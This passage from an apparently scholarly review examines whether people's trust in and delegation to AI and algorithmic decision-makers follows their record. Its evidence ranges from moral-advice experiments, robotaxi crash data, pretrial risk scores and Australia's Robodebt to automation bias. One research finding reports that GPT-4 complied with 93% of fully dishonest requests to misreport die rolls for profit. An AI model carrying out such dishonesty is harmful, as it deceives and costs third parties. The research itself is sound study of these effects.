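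A bad record may have mattered so much to Dietvorst's participants and so little to those who used AdviceAI because a bad forecast is usually easier to recognise than bad moral advice. People can check a forecast against what happened and agree that it was wrong. But someone who follows advice to break a promise to an uncle gets the extra $100, and nothing afterwards shows that the advice was bad.

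The tasks also differed. People choosing between an algorithm's advice and a human's have to think about which adviser is better, whereas Landes and colleagues' participants had already received the advice and had to think about a laptop. Someone might refuse to consult a bad adviser but still be swayed after hearing its recommendation.

### Advisers with unwelcome values

Myers and Everett varied advisers' values in four experiments, completed by July 2024, with a total of 2,604 people in the UK. The advisers were human or AI. Some gave utilitarian advice, recommending whatever would do the most good overall, and others gave non-utilitarian advice, based on the principle that some acts are wrong even when they have good consequences. In one dilemma, soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding unless someone smothers a crying baby. In another, someone can redirect poisonous gas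 from a room of several people into a room with one.

Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave identical advice, and they were more willing to blame anyone who followed the AI. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones when the victim's death was the means of saving the others, as in the baby dilemma, but more when the death was a side effect, as in the gas dilemma.

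Much of this effect came from people trusting advisers who agreed with them. Most participants would have redirected the gas, but they were divided about killing someone as a means of saving others. After adjusting for agreement, Myers and Everett found that participants trusted non-utilitarian advisers slightly more in both kinds of dilemma. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, also found that people were more willing to act on an AI's moral verdicts when these fitted their existing beliefs. People who generally liked AI were also more willing to act on its verdicts, whatever the verdict was.

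It is debatable whether trusting advisers who share one's values is a response to merit. For the participant it is, since someone who thinks it wrong to smother the baby will regard advice to do so as a mistake. But two people with opposite values would then trust advisers who give opposite advice, and no experimenter could say who had judged correctly. A developer who aimed for the highest trust ratings would end up with a system that agrees with as many people as possible.

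In one of Myers and Everett's experiments, a gunman tells an office worker called James that he will blow up the building unless James kills a colleague. One variation replaced James with a woman called Julie, and another raised the number of people James could save from five to 1,000. The 377 participants compared four advisers, without knowing at first that any might be an AI. One adviser always recommended killing the colleague and one never did. A third recommended it only when 1,000 lives were at stake. The fourth changed its advice only when James became Julie, a fault that most people would recognise whatever their values.

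Participants trusted the last adviser least, so they noticed inconsistency when they could see it. They trusted the adviser who never recommended killing most. When Myers and Everett then revealed that at least one adviser was an AI, 48.5% picked the one who always recommended killing as the most likely to be an AI. People may therefore distrust AI advisers in general because of values they assume AI has, even before an adviser has recommended anything.

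Participants who agreed with an AI's advice were also less confident that they would agree with it next time than those who agreed with the same advice from a human. They seem to have thought the AI's good answer might be a fluke. If people also think an AI's bad answers might be flukes, that could help explain why AdviceAI's absurdities did so little damage.

### Distrusting an AI and following it anyway

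Myers and Everett measured trust in the adviser but not whether the advice changed anyone's mind. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (Claessens, Bocian and colleagues, 2026) examined both among 6,896 people in 12 countries. People generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. But they still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, and more so when it was deontological. The values behind the advice may therefore affect its influence as well as people's trust. The paper appears to be the cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues cite.

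Military cadets behaved much the same way in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in combat. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," but about half of the cadets moved towards the utilitarian option when advised to take it, whether by a robot or a human. Most of those who moved changed their answer again when they then received the opposite advice. None of those advised by the robot said they had followed it blindly, and those who went along with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

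In a doctoral dissertation for the University of Regensburg, Wolff had people make a moral decision, read advice from an AI or a human, and decide again. AI and human advisers were about equally persuasive. Unlike in some other studies, people who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their decision. Better advice may therefore be more persuasive. But if Krügel and colleagues are right that people justify advice after taking it, some of Wolff's participants may have called the advice helpful because they had followed it.

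In these experiments, people's ratings of an adviser responded readily to its quality. Trust and willingness to follow advice fell when an AI talked nonsense or gave absurd reasons, and people also had less trust in an adviser who changed position over an irrelevant detail. Quality also affected whom people chose to rely on, at least when they had seen mistakes or could compare error rates. It had much less effect on how far advice swayed their own moral judgment. That influence barely changed with the AI's past performance or the source of its training examples, and it clearly fell only when the advice itself was ridiculous.

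Delegating a decision is probably more like choosing an adviser than like reading advice. People who let a machine decide have to commit before they see its answer, so they must rely on what they know or assume about the machine. This is a reason to expect quality to matter more in delegation than it did in Landes and colleagues' experiments, provided people know how good the machine is. None of the experiments that varied the quality of moral advice tested this.

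The experiments also did not vary familiarity. The most useful test would involve a bad system that people know well. The absurd version of AdviceAI comes closest, but people had only three exchanges with it. Those who used the useful version had the same number. If simply using a chatbot makes its advice more persuasive, both versions would have benefited equally, and comparing them would not show the effect. To detect it, Landes and colleagues would have needed another group that received the final advice without having used AdviceAI before.

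## Experiments in which delegating has real consequences

People's answers had no real consequences in Bigman and Gray's studies or in the experiments on moral advice. Economists get closer to real decisions by putting money at stake. In the usual laboratory design, a participant's choice or performance determines what somebody else earns, and the participant can decide alone or delegate to another person or a machine. In some versions, the person affected or an onlooker can then raise or cut the participant's pay. A hospital that adopts kidney-matching software is in much the same position as the participant.

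Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, found that people hesitated to give a machine a task that affected a third party. Observers also rewarded people less for choosing a machine than for choosing a human, as Hüholt and Szech (2026) recount in *Trusting machines with morality*. Neither distrust of the machine nor a belief that it would be of little use explained why people avoided it, and Gogoll and Uhl suggest that people may simply be averse to machines in moral matters. If so, beliefs about merit had little to do with their reluctance, but unfamiliarity with such machines could produce the same reluctance.

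### Blame when a machine gets it wrong

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) investigated whether people can escape punishment by delegating to a machine. In 2019, 149 people at a German university each had five minutes to solve ten pattern puzzles. They then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For some the agent was a fellow participant, and for others it was an algorithm. Gogoll and Uhl's earlier task was mathematical, and people rarely expect a computer to fail at mathematics, so the researchers chose puzzles that an algorithm could plausibly get wrong. They programmed the algorithm to do as well as the people in the room and showed participants how often the agent made mistakes.

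People did not avoid the algorithm in this experiment. Of those who could delegate to it, 56.2% did, compared with 46.1% of those who could delegate to a fellow participant, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants' own ability mattered more. Those who had done badly at the puzzles were more likely to delegate, and each extra error they thought they had made raised the odds by about half. So participants who could see an agent's record and had just tested their own ability delegated according to relative merit, even though the money at stake was someone else's.

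The people whose bonus was at stake said in advance how much they would add to or take from the delegator's pay, up to €4, in each possible case. The averages below are converted from the experiment's currency.

| Whose answers counted | Reward after success | Reward after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Own, when a human agent was available | €2.03 | €0.73 |
| Human agent's | €2.09 | €0.83 |
| Own, when a machine was available | €2.38 | €0.85 |
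| Machine's | €2.70 | €1.30 |

After a failure, people who had relied on the machine received 44 cents more than people who had relied on themselves, a statistically significant difference. Relying on a human made a difference of only 10 cents, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment. However, they did not test the two differences against each other and, judging by the two p-values, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. People who used the machine also received 32 cents more after a success, so participants may have slightly approved of using it whatever the outcome.

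Other experiments on blame have produced conflicting results. In Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, evaluators had to give up some of their own money to punish someone. They were more lenient towards selfish people who had received selfish advice, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. However, they held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's. Similarly, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people blame a human more for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate is an AI rather than another person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found no difference in how responsible or guilty people felt when they shared a decision about money with a computer instead of a person.

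In economic games described in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, players were about as generous towards someone who had chosen to let a language model decide as towards someone for whom the model had taken over at random. Delegating to a machine therefore looks like an unreliable way to avoid blame, though people may not know that when they delegate.

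### Thinking well of an AI that could take over

People may also delegate to spare themselves a hard choice. Hüholt and Szech asked people to choose between two donations. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child, but participants could step in and have $7 spent on vitamin A supplements for seven children instead. Both donations lower the risk that a small child dies, and the researchers carried out the choice for one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant. Those who delegated would never find out which donation went ahead. Participants learned nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was.

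In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with more than 4,800 Germans and Americans, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people kept the decision, but those who didn't want it were more willing to give it to an AI than to a stranger. Both experiments, unlike Gogoll and Uhl's, took place after chatbots had become common, and Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that people may now trust AI's moral choices more than those of the average person.

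The second experiment also tested another explanation. The donation was real for half the participants and imaginary for the rest. Everyone then rated AI's capability from 1 to 5, for example by saying how far they agreed that AI "can make good moral decisions".

| | Real donation | Imaginary donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated, when an AI was available | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Delegated, when a human was available | 15.9% | 20.7% |
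| Rating of AI, when an AI was available | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rating of AI, when a human was available | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Hüholt and Szech assigned people to these groups at random and told them nothing about the AI's quality. Yet people thought best of AI when they could hand it a real decision. The researchers attribute this to people who want to avoid a burdensome choice persuading themselves that the AI will make it well. Participants could do this easily because they knew nothing about the AI that would contradict a favorable opinion.

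The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit this account. Of the roughly 70 people who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the fewer than 30 who delegated to a human, 4% said the human would make a better decision and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. In the second experiment, 41% of people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy.

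A less cynical explanation for the higher ratings is that people who hear that researchers will let an AI give away real money may infer that it is competent, as Kramer's participants may have done with kidney exchange. This would also explain why ratings rose only when the AI was available and the donation was real. But ratings of AI's capacity to feel rose, while ratings of its capacity to think and plan did not, and a person inferring competence would more naturally credit the AI with better thinking. Many people object that a machine making moral decisions lacks feeling, so they may need to believe it can feel before they can comfortably let it decide.

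### Why a high opinion of AI proves little

In the Karlsruhe study, people who delegated to the AI rated it about 0.73 points higher than those who did not. If wanting to delegate improves people's opinion of the AI, some of this gap is a result of the decision and not its cause. That possibility, raised by the comparison between real and imaginary donations, makes the gap weaker evidence that people delegate because they believe in the AI's merit.

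Among people who could use the AI, the average rating was 0.18 points higher when the donation was real, but the averages don't show whose ratings rose. If only the 30% who delegated gave higher ratings, theirs would have risen by about 0.6 points, and self-justification would explain most of the 0.73-point gap. If everyone's ratings rose equally, self-justification would explain almost none of it.

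Self-reported belief in an AI's merit is therefore weak evidence that merit drives delegation, particularly when people give their opinion after deciding. Surveys in which regular users of AI think well of it have the same weakness, since people who already hand work to a chatbot have a reason to believe it does the work properly. Experiments that randomly assign the success rate participants are shown for a machine avoid this problem, because wanting to delegate cannot change that rate. Feier and colleagues avoided much of the problem by counting people's puzzle errors before offering them an agent.

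Also, only the person who has to make a decision can want to be spared it. Hüholt and Szech cite a study of hypothetical layoffs in which people delegated to AI mainly to avoid responsibility, while those affected by the decision tended to favour a human. A manager and an employee could know the same system equally well, agree about its error rate and still disagree about using it.

### Cheating through a machine

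Delegation can also be convenient because it earns people money. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed Americans ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point they reported. The true total was 35, so someone who reported a six every time gained 25 cents by lying. Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a machine report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

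| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for each number | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the participant picked | About 50% |
| A machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat, participants using rules had to tell the machine to report a six when the die showed a two, while those using the dial could ask for profit without mentioning lying. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares this to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

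In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half did so whichever method was available, with no clear difference between methods. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the training examples or the dial let them cheat discreetly. That opportunity did have a very large effect on what people asked the machine to do.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. In the die-rolling task, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of their instructions, and they asked humans to cheat about as often as they asked machines. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that GPT-4 complied with 93% of fully dishonest requests. Human agents did so for 42%, even though they could earn a bonus by complying. Afterwards, 74% of participants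 said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

Köbis and colleagues also ran a supplementary study that bears directly on merit. Participants saw how various agents had reported past die rolls and chose one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. They used the records to find the agents that reported the die least accurately, so their willingness to delegate fell as reliability rose, judged by the agreed standard of reporting what the die showed. People will delegate to a system because of its good record only if they also gain from what makes it good, or care about those who do.

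First results from another set of experiments also suggest that people judge delegation by what they gain from it. Terrucha and Köbis had people play four games in which helping others can conflict with self-interest, sometimes through an AI they had instructed. According to RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), players were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than making the decisions themselves. Delegation reduced cooperation in three of the games. In the fourth, the dictator game, where one person decides how to split a sum with another, it made people more generous.

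Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, found the opposite in a dictator game with $10. About 35% of people chose to involve ChatGPT, although this took longer, and those who did gave away less. Self-selection may explain the disagreement, since people who already meant to keep more money could have been drawn to ChatGPT. However, people with more generous dispositions were more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people feel worse about keeping money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility.

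### Advice as an excuse

People can use a machine's advice in a similar way while still making the decision themselves. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. Higher numbers were worth more, up to £3 for a six, and one person in ten was paid. Most participants first read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, written by a person or by GPT-J, a language model older than ChatGPT.

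Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already lying. Dishonest advice from the AI raised the average to 4.59, while honest advice from the AI left it almost unchanged at 4.00. Human advice had almost the same effects. Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice did not reduce cheating (the average was 4.61), although disclosure is a popular proposal for limiting the influence of AI.

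People seem to have followed the advice that suited them rather than showing ordinary moral deference, since honest advice did not work. Those who read dishonest advice rated lying as more justifiable than did those who read honest advice (41 versus 28 out of 100, among people who knew the source), as one would expect if the advice gave them an excuse. They also thought lying was more common, so some may have concluded that everybody lies. Honest advice may have failed partly because the people still lying were the hardest to persuade.

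### Small stakes and simple machines

The sums in these experiments were tiny. Someone who will cheat through a machine for 25 cents might be more careful with a tax return, or more tempted. Die-rolling games do predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging, but they measure honesty, not willingness to delegate. Higher stakes could make people less willing to delegate, because choosing a bad system would do more harm, or more willing, because a painful decision would be harder to face. In the Karlsruhe study, a real donation of a few dollars made people somewhat more willing to use the AI and less willing to use another person, but the same may not happen when the stakes are much higher, as in a decision about a kidney.

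Many of the participants were students or members of online panels. Those in Feier and colleagues' study were 23 years old on average. Hüholt and Szech found the same preference for AI over a stranger in their broader German and American samples, so that result, at least, does not depend on students.

The older studies also used very simple machines. Feier and colleagues' algorithm reproduced human scores, and the dial in Köbis and colleagues' first two studies controlled a short program that altered numbers until they reached a chosen total. People might respond differently to a chatbot that can discuss the decision. Köbis's and Terrucha's participants also kept control of the machine's instructions, so they gave up less than someone who lets a system decide who gets parole.

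None of these researchers varied how familiar the machine was, so they could not test whether a widely used system makes a better excuse than an obscure one.

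## Deployed systems and whether acceptance follows their record

Driverless taxis are now common in a few American cities but still rare in the rest of the country. No experiment has made a machine decision-maker so familiar to so many people. Courts and welfare agencies have also used algorithms for years, including some bad ones. If deployment alone led people to accept a system, they would come to accept all of these, whatever their record.

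A robotaxi is mostly what Bonnefon and colleagues call an implicit moral machine, because it rarely has to resolve a moral dilemma but can kill people by mistake. Its crash rate is therefore a fuller measure of its merit than the number of transplants is for kidney-exchange software.

### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places. The comparison is difficult because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the federal government, while about half of all crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes involving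 automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of those, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 |
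| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human average. Its cars had only two such crashes in Austin, too few to give a reliable rate for that city. Judging which crashes people would report is subjective. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the study can't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful, sober person.

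Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. There is less dispute about whether Waymo has an advantage at all. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes earlier comparisons, based on crash reports and insurance claims, that also favoured Waymo.

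Crash rates leave out other failures. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. City officials held a hearing about it the following March.

### Riders, neighbours and everyone else

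In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults about driverless cars. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one, compared with the average of 57% that Bautista and colleagues found across 29 countries. Riders were much more comfortable than non-riders. JD Power (2024), a market research firm, had found a similar gap in confidence between the two groups. *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026) reports another among 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents who were asked whether they trusted the cars to be safe.

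| Survey and answer | Riders | Non-riders where robotaxis operate | Wider comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop: extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | Not given | 5% of all non-riders |
| JD Power: confident in self-driving cars | 76% | 34% | 20% of the general population without experience |
| Guirado and colleagues: trust the cars to be safe | 82% | 43–45% | 13% nationally |

People who choose to ride in robotaxis differ from those who don't, so some of the gap in trust between the two groups would exist even if riding changed nobody's mind. This weakens JD Power's conclusion that experience drives trust. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 for *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* and found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a robotaxi, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. Riding was also nearly four times as common in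 the richest households as in the poorest. People with graduate degrees were more likely to have ridden, and about three times as likely to feel comfortable with the cars as people with no more than a high school education.

Comparing cities avoids part of this problem, because residents see robotaxis whether or not they ride in them. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari, January 2026) describes a survey of more than 3,000 Americans in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in those areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere. Kothari calls this "a classic case of seeing is believing". But Waymo chose its cities, and people who like new technology may be more likely to live in San Francisco. Guirado and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

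Los Angeles shows that years of exposure to a safe system don't necessarily convince people that it is safe. In a survey of 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026, USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) found that only 9% considered driverless cars safe from accidents. 12% said the same of taxis with human drivers, such as Uber's, a difference that could be chance. Yet Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate there was 71% below that of human drivers. More residents considered driverless cars safe from harassment (23%) than said so of Uber and similar services (17%). Anyone can see that a driverless car has no driver to harass them, but a lower crash rate is visible only in statistics.

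### What a ride can teach

Riders can't learn the crash rate from their own trips either. Someone who takes 100 trips of five miles each has about a 0.03% chance of being in an injury crash at Waymo's reported rate, and about a 0.19% chance at the rate Waymo gives for human drivers. Almost every rider would still get home unhurt if Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the average human driver, so its customers might become just as enthusiastic.

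Passengers do learn something about how the car handles traffic. Guirado and colleagues found that 45% of passengers worried about the system malfunctioning, compared with 63% of pedestrians and cyclists, while about 55% of each group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. The researchers interpret this as passengers updating their beliefs after watching the car perform. If so, passengers were responding to merit, though in a limited way. Alternatively, people who worried about malfunctions may never have ridden in the car.

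An earlier survey suggests that riding can leave beliefs about safety unchanged. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Taxi Concerns Revealed by JD Power Survey* describes a 2023 study of 408 people in San Francisco and Phoenix, in which nearly 60% of both riders and non-riders did not believe that self-driving cars were safer than humans. If the gap in confidence between riders and non-riders was as large in 2023 as in 2024, the riders' extra confidence must have come from something other than a belief that the cars drove better than people. They may have thought the cars were safe enough.

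In San Francisco, support for autonomous vehicles rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, according to GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours the cars, but a later San Francisco Chronicle poll, reported by Mass Transit, also found a largely positive view. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports the reasons given by 539 supporters. The most common, given by 30%, was that the cars were safer than human drivers, and another 16% said they were safer than ride-shares. These supporters cite merit, but Hüholt and Szech's experiment suggests that people can also come to think well of a machine because they want to use it.

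The cars on the street also changed between the two polls, because Waymo's rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operations in October 2023, soon after the first poll. The polls can't show whether support grew because people got used to robotaxis, because Waymo's record was good, or because a company with a worse reputation had left.

National figures offer less support for the idea that deployment increases acceptance. In 2026, JD Power found that awareness of self-driving technology was improving, but fewer than one in four consumers were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo declined during the year, although more of them considered using it. Everett and colleagues' warning against treating use as a sign of trust seems to apply to self-driving taxis too.

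### After a serious crash

A crash can make a system better known and less popular at the same time. In May 2016, a Tesla driver died while the car's driver-assistance system was on. The consultancy AlixPartners surveyed Americans shortly before and soon after the news broke. Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016) reports that awareness of self-driving technology rose by about 10 percentage points while interest in it fell by about three. The fall was small, but interest should have risen if mere exposure were the only influence.

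In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. After this and other incidents that spring, 73% of American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, as FI Showroom's *AAA* (2018) reports. Among millennials the figure rose from 49% at the end of 2017 to 64%, according to Fortune (2018). AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so the added fear extended to companies that had nothing to do with the crash. That is reasonable if all the cars share a weakness, but otherwise a safe company loses trust because of another company's failure, and acceptance no longer tracks each system's reliability.

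Cruise's crash in October 2023 also had consequences out of proportion to what one crash can show about reliability. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, partly because officials said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. They were therefore reacting to the company's honesty as well as its driving, and doubts about honesty are a good reason to distrust a company that reports its own record.

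Deaths attract the most attention, but they are so rare that they are among the worst guides to which system is safer. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but if they had been as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had a one-in-three chance of going that far without a fatal crash. People who judged by deaths alone might praise a poor system for years or abandon a good one after its first fatality.

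These reactions are consistent with Dietvorst's and Tariq's experiments, in which visible errors turned people against algorithms. San Franciscans' later enthusiasm suggests that people can recover from a bad experience, though perhaps only when a different company operates the cars.

### Judges who had years to get used to risk scores

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and whether to require cash bail. Many courts give judges a risk score, which predicts how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. One of the most common, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, pending charges, past convictions and past failures to appear in court. It rates the risk of each outcome from 1 to 6 and adds a warning if it predicts violence. The judge still makes the decision. But judges see far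 more cases than any participant in an experiment and have time to learn whether the score is good advice.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this score in Dane County, Wisconsin, by randomising whether the judge saw it in each of 1,891 cases. Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did after release, so there was little sign of automation bias. There was weak evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky.

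The judge may have been right not to rely on the algorithm's score. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used the same trial and found that the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that letting the algorithm decide alone would have produced worse results than the judge did. The judge therefore relied little on a tool that had little merit in this court, but could not have known the results of an analysis that came years later, so this may have been habit or luck.

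In 2011, a new Kentucky law required judges to consider risk scores and made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, analysed more than a million criminal cases and found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases. Both effects faded over time as judges returned to their old habits. The mere-exposure effect would predict the reverse, with judges coming to like the scores more as they used them.

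Kentucky's judges may have been reacting to results, because missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. But they could see only some of the errors. A judge may read about a new crime by a defendant they released, but never learns that a defendant they detained would have been safe to release. A judge who learned only from experience would therefore come to see the scores as too lenient, even if they were too harsh just as often. Judges were not randomly assigned to see bad outcomes, so the decline could also be simply a return to habit.

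Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a later paper by Albright, compared cases with and without a lenient recommendation and found that the recommendation itself made judges more lenient. Albright suggests that it gave them cover if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. This resembles the laboratory evidence that people use machines to share responsibility, a motive unrelated to the score's accuracy.

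In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges received risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Judges adjusted their sentences in response, but the scores brought no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the algorithm rated as high risk because young people reoffend more. In simulations, following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but treated young defendants more harshly. Measuring the algorithm's accuracy cannot settle whether judges were wrong to depart from it, because that depends on whether youth should count for or against a defendant.

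### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a bad system can stay in use after the people it affects notice its errors. The government tested it in 2015 and expanded it in 2016 to recover welfare payments it believed people had received by under-reporting their income. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office had annual figures. The software divided each person's annual earnings evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported.

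Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months, loses the job, and correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefits. The software averages the year's earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it wrongly counts A$13,000 as undeclared income. People in this position had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Government staff had previously investigated such mismatches, and the scheme saved money by removing most of that work.

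The Australian government said in early 2017 that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing. That figure leaves out anyone who paid a false debt because they had lost their payslips. Averaging was also not a lawful basis for a debt, so every debt based on it alone was invalid. The settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021 covered about A$1.76 billion in debts claimed from roughly 433,000 people.

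Recipients noticed quickly, and by early 2017 they were sharing their cases online under the name #NotMyDebt. Government lawyers had raised doubts in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against averaging. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients did not hear why successful claimants had escaped their debts. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case.

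The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) blamed the promise of budget savings and officials who failed to act on, or disclose, the legal doubts. Collecting money from people who could not disprove their debts also made the scheme appear to work. Its critics still opposed it after more than three years of familiarity, which fits the account that people turn against a system as they learn its record. But protests and lawsuits come from those with the most reason to complain, so they can't show how opinion changed among recipients as a whole. Recipients' willingness to delegate would have made little difference anyway, because they could not choose to have a human decide instead.

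### Deployment before consent

Robotaxis affect other road users who did not choose to use them. In August 2023, a California regulator allowed Waymo and Cruise to offer paid rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials. GrowSF's poll the following month found 51% of residents opposed to autonomous vehicles. Majority support came after the cars were already in use. When acceptance follows deployment, readers can learn little about the public's earlier willingness from a survey that finds the two together. Companies may also expand where they expect public support, so acceptance and deployment can influence each other.

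In 2020, Californians voted directly on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with decisions based on risk assessments, and about 56% rejected it. The vote is a poor measure of attitudes to algorithms, because it also decided the future of cash bail, and the bail industry campaigned against the change. Many counties already used risk scores, and the result did not require them to stop. Such votes are rare, although 74% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport.

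People who want to judge a system by its record often can't see that record. Defendants rarely see how often a risk score is wrong, and Robodebt's recipients could not read the tribunal's rulings. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a competitor's robotaxi therefore can't make the side-by-side comparison that Bigman and Gray gave their participants.

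## What the evidence implies for oversight

When the public can't see how often a system errs, the usual safeguard is a person who checks its decisions. Krügel and colleagues point out that this works only if the person examines the machine's advice and decides independently when something looks wrong. Automation bias defeats the safeguard because the checker approves the output without really checking it.

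*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot missile systems that killed three people. The software that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles had failed, and established practice was to default to the automatic settings. A more experienced crew might have caught the error, or might have trusted the software even more.

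### Whether experience makes people better at checking

Horowitz and Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, a simplified version of the Patriot crews' task. Participants practised on five aircraft, then had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten more belonged to their own country or an adversary. After most answers, they received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

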